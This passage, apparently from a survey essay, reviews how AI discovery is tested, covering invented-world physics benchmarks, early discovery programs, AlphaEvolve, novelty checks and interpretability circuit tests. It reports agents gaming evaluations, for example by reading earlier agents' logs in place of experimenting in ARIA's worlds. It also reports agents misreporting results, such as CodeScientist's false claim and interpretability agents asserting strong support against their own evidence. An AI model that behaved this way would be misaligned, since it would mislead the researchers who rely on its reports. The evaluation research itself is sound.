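Einstein's route was also not the only one. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, summarise a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached the same equations from quantum field theory, mostly by deduction. Their own counterexample is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in units of

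$$E = h\nu$$

where $\nu$ is the frequency of the light and $h$ is a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot body radiates an infinite amount of energy, and Planck's assumption removed the infinity. Nobody has to imagine a bodily sensation to see that an infinite answer is wrong.

Balani and Panda still think that language models lack something, because they believe a system gives up a basic rule only when keeping it harms the system, and being wrong does not harm a model with fixed parameters. Their claim that induction could not have helped Planck is too strong. He found his radiation formula in October 1900 by fitting it to new measurements, and explained it with energy units two months later. A program like BACON might have found the formula.

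Zahavy's best experimental evidence comes from work by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues on an AI model of planetary orbits. As Science and Technology Daily describes it, the researchers gave the model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, hoping it would find the law, but it produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong. This shows that a model can learn a lot from data without finding the underlying rule, though this one was not a general-purpose language model.

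Models have since done things that would be hard to explain if they were generally unable to perform abduction. Google's co-scientist proposed a cause for the puzzling spread of DNA islands between bacterial species. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, reports that an OpenAI model can research open historical problems from end to end and form its own hypotheses. In May 2026, an AI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a genuine conceptual advance because the model introduced small new abstractions and did not simply search by brute force, although it also drew on ideas already in the literature.

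None of these results is a new principle of physics, and Zahavy limits the proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences. Kenneth Chang's *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (2026), a Russian translation of a *New York Times* article, reports that AI has revolutionised parts of mathematics but that physics is different. So Zahavy may be right about what language models have not yet done in physics, but how Einstein happened to think is not enough to show that they are structurally incapable of it.

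### How a world with invented laws works

The second way to keep the answer out of a model's training text is to make up the answer. Suppose that gravity in a simulated world weakens with distance as $1/r^{1.5}$ instead of $1/r^2$. A model that recites Newton's law will predict that doubling the distance divides the force by 4. A measurement will show that it divides the force by $2^{1.5} \approx 2.8$, from which the model can work out the correct exponent.

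NewtonBench contains 324 tasks of roughly this kind, in 12 areas of physics. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models solved about 30% of NewtonBench's complex tasks, and that a little noise in the measurements halved their performance. Wiemann and colleagues object that NewtonBench changes the numbers in a known law but keeps its general form, so the model does not have to work out what kind of equation to look for.

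ARIA, a British research funding agency, went further in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) by building five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five rules that differ completely from Earth's, and three to six fictitious instruments. ARIA keeps the details secret so they don't end up in training data.

An agent called Albert explores each world. One part takes initial measurements, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third picks the hypothesis to test, and a fourth operates the instruments. The cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. Two language models then count how many of the hidden rules the theory contains, and people check many of the counts.

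In the chemistry world, Albert found all five rules when it ran on GPT-5.5 but only two on Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Newer models scored much higher than those from six months earlier.

The scoring is generous. ARIA reports the best of three runs in each world, so an agent with a one-in-three chance of finding every rule in a given run would get full marks about 70% of the time. It also doesn't penalize false rules.

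Invented laws don't prevent every kind of leakage either. In early runs, some agents looked through logs left by previous agents instead of doing their own experiments, and ARIA had to block access to the logs. ARIA also warns that the rules may suit language models if language models help design the worlds.

### Finding what nobody mentioned

Wiemann and colleagues built *DiscoverPhysics* so that agents would have to work out for themselves which features of a world matter. It has 22 simulated worlds, including some with invisible particles, extra dimensions or forces that change over time. The agent releases test particles, chooses when to measure them and receives noisy readings of their positions and velocities. It is told that the laws may differ from ours, but not how.

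At the end it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. It passes if the program's error on new particles is below 10% of the variance in their movement and a language model scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1. The table shows four of the eleven models tested.

| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts | Average explanation score | Average prediction error |
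|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.28 | 2.8 |

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed fewer worlds than Claude Opus 4.7. Its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments, while its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues think it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers in it. Opus's explanations kept improving as it collected more data. This is some evidence against Balani and Panda's view that a model with fixed parameters has no reason to give up a wrong rule.

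Both models did better when they chose their own experiments than when the testers placed the particles at random. But even the best models failed when the world contained hidden structure, such as dark matter or a third species of particle. Finding hidden structure is the part of discovery that BACON skipped, because its variables were prepared for it. Zahavy would also expect models to fail here, although Wiemann and colleagues attribute most failures to too little experimentation, which is easier to fix than a missing kind of inference.

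### When knowledge gets in the way

In Zhang (2026), *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, models receive 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and cannot do experiments. They must infer the rules, restate them precisely, make numerical predictions and then look for errors in their own work. Each step runs in a new session that contains only the model's earlier answers.

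One of Zhang's worlds obeys $F = mv$ instead of Newton's $F = ma$, so a steady push produces a steady speed. If a push lasts twice as long, an object starting from rest travels twice as far in this world, but four times as far under Newton's law. A model that reverts to Newton's law will correctly predict that the object travels farther but get the distance wrong.

In the hardest world Zhang tested, which has invented laws in four areas of physics, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often used real-world formulas to calculate its size. Together they passed 6 of 15 runs in the $F = mv$ world, 6 of 15 in a world based on Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in the hardest one. When a run contained an error, the model's own review missed it at least two-thirds of the time.

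These results are good evidence that the models weren't reciting an answer, since reciting made them fail. But the results may underestimate how well a model would do in real research, where most new findings agree with nearly everything already known. What a model has read usually helps it there, but is a handicap in an invented world.

### What the designers still choose

Testing a system in an invented world almost eliminates the chance that it has memorised the target result, and testers can make new worlds when the old ones become known. The testers also know the true laws exactly, whereas a published finding may turn out to depend on the training settings used in the original experiment.

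But someone still has to write the laws and decide which quantities exist, what the instruments can measure and how complicated a law may be. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds, though unusual, were designed by people, and that each has few particles and little of the mess of a real laboratory. As in other rediscovery tests, the agent can also assume that there is something to find and that its instruments are enough to find it.

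Testers could give the agent fewer hints by including instruments that measure nothing useful and some worlds that contain only random noise. The share of those random worlds in which the agent reports a law would show how often it invents one.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends both invented worlds and tests with a historical cutoff. It also considers the possibility that systems pass these tests but produce no comparable advances in real physics. That would count against treating the tests as a guide to discovery, but it could also happen because physics has few simple theories left that anyone can test with today's experiments. In that case, people would be failing to find them too.

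## The record of systems that produced new results

If rediscovery is a sign that a system can discover, some of the systems that recovered known results should have gone on to find new ones, and a few did. The success rate is hard to estimate, because developers publicise successes and many of the early programs never had an open problem to work on.

### Early programs with new findings

| System | Known results it recovered | New result | Who confirmed the new result |
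|---|---|---|---|
| BACON | Laws of physics and chemistry | None reported | |
| AM | Primes, unique factorisation | Nothing important | |
| Meta-DENDRAL | Published rules for how two classes of molecule break up | Rules for three families of steroids | Chemists on the project and a journal's referees |
| Swanson's literature method | None beforehand | Fish oil may help people with Raynaud's syndrome | Doctors who ran a clinical trial |
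| Adam | Genes in a well-studied yeast pathway | Genes for several yeast enzymes | Its builders, using more direct experiments |

BACON's developers ran it on laws they already knew, so its lack of new findings is not a failure. AM explored freely, and Lenat counted two of its ideas as discoveries, but neither was both new and important.

Meta-DENDRAL, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s, found new rules for interpreting data from mass spectrometers, which break molecules into fragments and measure the fragments' masses. Chemists can identify a molecule from its fragments if they know which bonds tend to break. The program searched for rules linking molecules of known structure to their measured fragments. Its builders first checked that it could recover published rules for amines and oestrogens. They then gave it three related families of steroids, the mono-, di- and triketoandrostanes,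 for which nobody had published rules. In 1976 the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* published the rules it found.

Here a rediscovery test correctly predicted a discovery, but the new problem was very similar to the old ones. Chemists chose the steroids and supplied the measurements, and the program built its rules from a fixed set of chemical terms.

The DENDRAL programs that worked out the structure of unknown molecules were less successful at finding things that chemists had missed. In their case study of the project, Lindsay and colleagues describe an informal check of about a dozen published papers. The software often found other structures that fitted the published evidence, but later experiments showed that the chemists had been right in all but one case.

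Adam was a robot that proposed and tested hypotheses about yeast. King, who led the project, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through cycles of hypothesis and physical experiment. It looked for the genes that encode "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believe an organism has but can't match to a gene. Adam's builders explain in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* that it proposed candidate genes by combining a logical model of yeast metabolism with standard searches for similar genes. It then grew yeast strains that lacked a candidate gene and measured how adding particular nutrients changed their growth. According to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design for uncovering biological networks*, people only had to maintain the equipment and replenish supplies.

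In 2004, an earlier version of the robot Adam passed a rediscovery test on a pathway whose genes biologists already knew. It chose experiments about as well as people did, and far more efficiently than a program that picked them at random or always took the cheapest. In 2009, King's team reported in *Science* that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. The team checked three of the genes by hand with purified proteins, and the results supported Adam's conclusion.

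The team also searched the literature and found strong existing evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. This was an unusually good, though accidental, rediscovery test, because the builders didn't know the answers existed and so could not have steered the robot towards them. It also shows how easily a team can mistake a rediscovery for a discovery.

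### Fish oil and the tests that followed

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for discoveries that were already implicit in published papers. In 1986 he noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. No paper connected the two findings, and Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's. In general, if one set of papers links A to B and a separate set links B to C, the method suggests a link between A and C.

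A small controlled trial in 1989 found that fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, the form with no underlying disease, tolerate cold for longer, but did not help those with the secondary form. Swanson had no part in the trial, which makes his idea that fish oil could treat Raynaud's one of the best-confirmed early discoveries. But he had done much of the searching and reading himself, so the result supports his method more than it supports any program.

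Other researchers then wrote programs to automate Swanson's method and tested whether the programs could reproduce his findings. Michael Gordon and Robert Lindsay, who also worked on DENDRAL, ran this test on the fish oil case in 1996. Later developers usually tested their programs on fish oil and on Swanson's second finding, a link between migraine and magnesium. A typical program read only papers published before Swanson's article and ranked hundreds of possible treatments, and its developers reported where fish oil ranked.

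These tests had the same faults as BACON's. The developers knew the answer and could adjust the program's filters until fish oil rose up the list. Two cases were also far too few to estimate how often a program's suggestions are right. In 2009 Meliha Yetisgen-Yildiz and Wanda Pratt raised this objection and proposed splitting the literature by date. A program reads everything published before a cutoff, such as the start of 2000, and predicts which terms will become linked to a given disease. The testers then count how many of those terms first appear with the disease in papers published after the cutoff.

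A date split supplies thousands of test cases without anyone choosing them by hand. However, critics point out that two terms can appear together in a paper without anyone having discovered anything. A program can score well by predicting that heavily studied drugs and genes will appear in more papers. The test also penalizes a program for suggesting a true link that nobody has published, although that is the most valuable kind of suggestion. A test that used papers up to 1980 as the input and papers from 1981 to 1985 as the answer key would have counted fish oil for Raynaud's as a mistake.

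A date split gives a system only work published before a chosen date and tests whether it can predict later results. King considers this stronger than an ordinary rediscovery test, but warns that later knowledge can still reach the system indirectly. For a language model, the date must also fall after its knowledge cutoff, which leaves only a year or two of papers to test it on.

### AlphaEvolve on both counts

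Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve allows a direct comparison of rediscovery and discovery, because its developers tried it on many problems that already had a best known result. Language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the system builds on the better ones (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

Google DeepMind (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and found a better one in 20%. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report that, on a set of 67 problems, the system matched the best known result on most and improved on several.

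One of the improvements concerns the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions it is unknown, but AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous best. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the system evolves search programs instead of writing down an arrangement directly. Each program starts from the best arrangement so far and has a fixed time to improve it.

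Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of the problems and beat it on about 20%. These figures are the closest available estimate of how often a system that can rediscover known results also finds new ones. They probably understate the system's ability, because some of the known results may already be the best possible. The matches are also weaker evidence than the improvements, because the underlying models may have read about the known solutions but can't have read about solutions nobody had found.

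The rate applies only to problems of this type. Simon Frieder, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, said in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* that AlphaEvolve would probably suit only the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can pose as problems for code to solve. Mathematicians can sometimes widen that slice by posing part of a larger problem this way. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes a problem about dividing a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between groups. Computer scientists had proved that even getting within a factor of 0.9883 of the best division is intractable. They needed a better "gadget" to strengthen the theorem. A gadget is a small network with special properties that an existing proof can use as a component. AlphaEvolve searched for the gadget, and using it in the existing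 proof gave the stronger theorem.

### Open problems solved in 2026

In 2026 AI solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, so nobody needs a rediscovery test to show that AI can make discoveries in this field. Three of the results also illustrate different ways to check a discovery without an answer key.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The company's model Claude helped find the proof, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community ran several independent checks and certified it the next day.

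By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that if a map defined by polynomials passes a certain local test everywhere, another set of polynomials can undo it. The counterexample passes the test but cannot be undone. Checking it means calculating a determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

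In May, a model from OpenAI disproved Erdős's conjectured limit on how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The argument needed experts to check it, and The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified it.

Lean makes discoveries easy to recognise because only a small part of it, the kernel, has to be trustworthy. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, so nobody has to read the 17 million lines. People still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. This takes some care, because a correct proof of a wrongly stated theorem is useless, but it takes about as long for a huge proof as for a short one.

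A system can also be less reliable when its results are easy to check. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. In 3,000 attempts, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and the checker will identify the successful attempt.

In October, OpenAI released a much larger set of results, which gives some idea of a success rate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, or roughly 9%. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project, which promotes the Lean proof assistant. The next day, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that proof assistants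 catch.

### Machine-learning research without a proof checker

Most machine-learning results can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. *CODESCIENTIST* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) shows how much checking such results need. The system it describes read pairs of papers about AI agents, proposed experiments, wrote and ran the code, and reported its findings.

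| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Ideas the system generated | About 2,000 |
| Ideas an expert selected | 50 |
| Attempts to run an experiment, five per idea | 250 |
| Attempts that ended successfully | 41% |
| Claimed discoveries | 19 |
| Discoveries that passed three outside reviewers | 13 |
| Discoveries that also survived a check of the code and a larger rerun | 6 |

The outside reviewers read only the papers, as conference reviewers usually do. A member of the team then read the code and logs and repeated the experiments with more data. Four of the eight claims that all three reviewers had accepted as sound and new failed this second check. Three of the failed claims were that a modified agent beat a standard one, and in each case the advantage disappeared in the larger experiment.

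The system also falsely reported that an agent did better when it verified its map of relationships before using it. The code built the map, but the agent never used it and chose its actions at random. No reader could have noticed this from the paper alone. Jansen and colleagues warn that the faulty part may be a line or two in a long program.

The paper describes the six surviving results as incremental. One is that a language model's stated confidence in its predictions about a simulated world is only weakly related to whether they are correct, which other researchers had already shown for other tasks. The system ran mainly on a model from 2024. Newer models would make fewer coding errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

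In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 140 tasks. In each task, an agent has to invent a better version of one component of a machine-learning system, such as an optimiser or a training objective. The agent receives complete code for the best human methods that the team could reproduce, so it gains nothing by recalling a known method. It also can't raise its score by using a bigger model or changing the evaluation, and the new method has to work in at least three settings.

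Scores run from 0 to 100, where 0 is the worst human method supplied and 50 is usually the best human result on a single measure. No single method is best on every measure, so the best human methods average 42.6 overall. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9 and GPT-5.4 27.8, though Opus beat the human average in two of the 12 research areas, robotics and optimisation. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores are probably out of date.

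Experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. Recombination can produce real discoveries, as Swanson showed, but here it usually did not beat the original methods. The agents rarely proposed new mechanisms and seldom explained why those mechanisms should work.

Lyu and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search similar to AlphaEvolve's. They gave the search its scores in two of a task's three settings and withheld the third. The visible scores held steady or rose, while performance in the hidden setting fell. Optimizing hard for the score doesn't cause this problem when AlphaEvolve searches for an arrangement of 593 spheres, because any arrangement that passes the test is valid, but a training method that scores well on two datasets may work only on those two.

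Giving agents more control over their experiments did not help either. On five tasks about training language models, the agents could divide a computing budget between small and large trials, but four of the five models did worse than under the fixed schedule. This agrees with the results of InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations, where agents also had trouble interpreting trial results.

### Finding out whether a result is new

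A correct result that seems new may already have been published. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. These searches were useful but produced no new solutions. The site had listed the problems as open only because Bloom did not know of a solution.

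An overlap with earlier work can also take years to notice. In the late 1990s HR, a program by Simon Colton that invents mathematical concepts, proposed numbers that are divisible by the number of divisors they have. For example, 8 has four divisors and is divisible by 4. Colton published them as a machine invention, but Curtis Cooper and Robert Kennedy had defined the same numbers in 1990.

Whether a result is new sometimes depends on exactly what is claimed. Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Shmuel Winograd had already published a method that needs 48 in the 1960s, but it works only when the entries can be multiplied in any order. That is true of numbers but not of matrices, so Winograd's method can't be applied repeatedly to the blocks of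 a larger matrix, which is the main use of such methods. AlphaEvolve's method is new because it needs only 48 multiplications and can be applied this way.

King argues that a search for prior art should cover papers, preprints, patents, databases and any other sources the model could use. Most AI research systems instead run an automatic check, in which a language model compares a proposed idea with a handful of similar papers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues audited seven such checks in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) and built an alternative called ClaimNov.

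A model rewrote each of 95 recent papers as four new-looking proposals, each more heavily disguised than the last. A good novelty check should reject these 380 disguised copies when the original paper is in its reference collection and accept them when it is not. It should also accept 400 ideas that were absent from earlier papers but partly appeared in later ones. The table shows ClaimNov and five of the seven existing checks.

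| Check | Copies rejected, original present | Copies rejected, original removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| Word-matching filter | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The filter by Si and colleagues rejected every copy, but only because it rejected nearly everything. A research system that used it would reject most of its real discoveries before testing them.

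ClaimNov judges a proposal one claim at a time. A language model extracts up to four claims about the problem, method, resources or results. For each claim, the system finds the most similar claims in earlier papers and rates how fully each one covers it, from 0 to 1. It then sorts these ratings from highest to lowest, $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_k$, and combines them so that each counts half as much as the one before:

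$$\text{coverage} = \frac{e_1 + \frac{1}{2}e_2 + \frac{1}{4}e_3 + \dots}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots}$$

For example, if three matches are rated 1, 0.25 and 0, coverage is $1.125/1.75 \approx 0.64$ and the claim's novelty is 0.36. A stronger model reads the claims, matches and ratings, and decides whether the whole proposal is new.

When Liu and colleagues replaced that last judgement with a simpler rule that rejected any proposal with a central claim already in the literature, the system caught all 380 copies but also rejected 57% of the later-published ideas. Most new work repeats some old claims. In another test, they inserted one known contribution into each of 100 new ideas. ClaimNov accepted 91 of these ideas, and CoI-Agent accepted 76.

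The audit did not test the hardest part of the job, searching the whole literature, because each copy came with at most 20 papers, which might or might not include the original. Bloom's missing solutions and Adam's six enzymes were failures of search. ClaimNov did worse than a simple measure of text similarity in a harder test based on real peer reviews. Its top match was the paper a reviewer had cited against a claim in 21% of cases, compared with 37% for the simpler measure.

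### How much of the output people put in

Even a result that appears nowhere in the literature may owe more to a program's builders than to the program. Graeme Ritchie, one of AM's critics in 1984, proposed a way to measure this in *Assessing Creativity* (2001). Ritchie calls the examples that guided the builders the inspiring set, $I$. If $R$ is the set of results that the program produces, two of the measures are

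$$\frac{|I \cap R|}{|I|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - \frac{|I \cap R|}{|R|}$$

One measure is the share of the inspiring examples that the program reproduces, and another is the share of its output that lies outside them. Suppose the builders had 50 theorems in mind, and the program produces 200 results that include 40 of those theorems. It scores 0.8 on both measures. Ritchie counts a high rate of reproduction in a program's favour, but has further measures for the quality of the other 160 results. If those results are all worthless, the program can only repeat the theorems its builders had in mind.

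These measures don't show which part of the input was responsible. In *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity* (2001), Colton, Alison Pease and Ritchie suggest removing some of the program's knowledge and running it again. If the program loses only results from the inspiring set, the builders probably added that knowledge to get those results, and the program is fine-tuned. If valuable new results disappear too, the knowledge was more generally useful. This test should expose components like AM's Canonize operation, which AM used only to get from bags to numbers.

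Jansen and colleagues ran a rough version of the test on CodeScientist. An expert had chosen 50 ideas and added a few sentences of advice to each. Without the advice, the system still made four of the six surviving discoveries. In a separate pilot without any human input, 100 ideas led to only two discoveries that passed the team's own review. The expert's choice of ideas therefore seems to have mattered more than the advice, although results vary so much between runs that these numbers are only suggestive.

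A language model's inspiring set includes everything in its training text. Nobody can remove one theorem from a trained model and be sure that every trace of it is gone. Training a new model only on text that predates the theorem comes closest, but such models are still too weak to make a fair comparison.

### King's standard

King concludes that the strongest evidence comes from testing a system on a question nobody has answered. Before anyone knows the result, the testers should fix and record the question, the information available to the system, its configuration and what people contributed. An independent experiment, observation or formal proof should then decide whether the answer is right. King would also weigh each human contribution by its importance, since refilling a robot's chemicals matters less than supplying the decisive idea. The system should also be able to repeat its success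 on other problems.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis easily meets the requirements for an unanswered question and a formal check. It is less clear how much Claude contributed. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and nobody decided in advance who would do what. That matters to a laboratory that wants to know what the model can do without a mathematician's help, though it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. OpenAI's 4,000 problems are better evidence of what a model can do without such help. Most of the problems were given a single prompt, so the human contribution was small and easy to record, and the count includes the many failures.

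## Tests on alignment research itself

Few alignment questions have a settled answer, and almost none has an answer that a proof assistant could check. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is a partial exception because researchers have published detailed accounts of how particular models do particular tasks. Evaluators have used these accounts for rediscovery tests. For some other alignment problems, evaluators have instead given agents a score to improve.

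### Rediscovering circuits

A language model predicts the next word using many small components. Attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones, and layers called MLPs transform the information held at each word. A circuit is the set of components that together carry out one task.

The best-known circuit is in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. It performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from John, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end.

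Software can find which components belong to a circuit, but people still need a lot of time to work out what each one does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could do this part. For each of six published circuit analyses, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 received the list of components and 20 example prompts, but not the human explanations.

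The agent studied one component at a time. It could see which words a head attends to and which next word the model would predict partway through its computation. It could also replace a component's output with that component's output on a different prompt. If this changes the answer from Mary to John, the component probably carries information about which name to choose. After each round, the agent listed three to five hypotheses and picked its next experiments. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 matched each description to one of the human explanations of the circuit.

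The agent agreed with the published explanations often enough to look competitive with human experts. However, matching them was easier than it sounds, because the published analyses sort their components into between two and seven groups. With two groups, a random match is right half the time.

### Problems beneath the agreement

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments. Claude listed individual attention heads by layer and number, along with their published roles. This knowledge would have been easy to miss in the agent's earlier work, because the agent had not said that it recognised the task, had mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and had made mistakes.

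On other tasks Claude did not say that it knew the findings, but it could often guess them. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. Claude guessed a procedure close to the published one without running an experiment. Only a few kinds of component appear in this literature, so there are few plausible guesses.

To find out how much the agent relied on memory in the IOI task, Haklay and colleagues scrambled its experimental results. Each result it received was a mixture,

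$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

An agent that only recited the paper would be equally accurate at every value of $\alpha$. This agent's accuracy fell sharply once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, so it was using the evidence. Below 0.7 its accuracy hardly fell, either because the real pattern was still visible or because the agent relied on its memory of the paper. The test therefore doesn't show how much memory contributed to the result.

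Haklay and colleagues also gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass. The model couldn't choose experiments or follow up on surprising results, yet it did about as well as the agent. They still consider the agent's ability to test its own hypotheses a real advantage, which the score doesn't capture because it compares only final explanations. The agent's experiments may instead have added little. Either way, the score is a poor measure of research ability, since a system can do about as well without designing any experiments.

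Some of the published answers were doubtful. An earlier paper had labelled one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 samples of ordinary text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head accurately could lose marks for contradicting the published label.

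### Swapping components

As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging them should barely change the model's behaviour. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what it copies (OV). The test swaps each set between two heads and measures how far the model's predictions shift. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

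$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the predictions stay the same and grows as they change.

In a good grouping, heads are close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this. If $a$ is a head's average distance to its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which runs from −1 to 1. The table shows average scores for random groupings, the published groupings and the two systems' groupings.

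| Circuit | Random | Published | Agent | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than chance, but on most circuits they did clearly worse than the human researchers. The gap was larger than it had appeared from the agreement scores.

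The swap test can also grade work on a circuit that nobody has explained, which no rediscovery test can do. But it checks only how the agent groups the heads, so an agent could describe a group's job wrongly without changing the score. Heads in different layers also receive different inputs, so two of them might do the same job without being interchangeable. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

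In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided doubtful labels by using circuits whose purpose was already known. They used 84 small networks that other researchers had built from short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. They left out the IOI circuit because an agent might remember it. The agent had to give each component one of five labels, describe its role and say what the whole network does.

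The highest scores by any model were 79% for labelling components and 83% for describing tasks. These figures somewhat overstate the agents' ability. One label covers 72 of the 163 components, so always choosing it would score 44%. The agent also saw examples of each network's inputs and outputs, and could sometimes infer the task from them without examining the circuit. On the descriptions of individual components, which are harder to guess, no model scored more than 59% of the available marks.

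The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and failed later because of incomplete tests, broken code or questions they left unresolved. Agents in the shadow evaluations had the same weakness, so it isn't limited to interpretability.

### A conclusion against the agent's own evidence

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator that reruns the code behind interpretability research instead of only reading the report. They tried it on 30 projects. Agents had produced ten replications of published work and ten studies of open questions, and people had written the other ten.

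In one replication, an agent studied the IOI circuit and concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis it had been given. A correct circuit should preserve most of the full model's preference for the right name. The agent's circuit preserved −4.2%, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have recalled the published work. A grader who compared only the agent's conclusion with the published one would have marked it correct.

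An agent studying an open question made a similar mistake. It claimed to have found the circuit that a model uses for unanswerable questions, but disabling that circuit had 0.73 times the effect of disabling randomly chosen components. Because the question was open, memory of a known answer is less likely to explain this mistake. Bai and colleagues say that research agents often report positive results on weak evidence.

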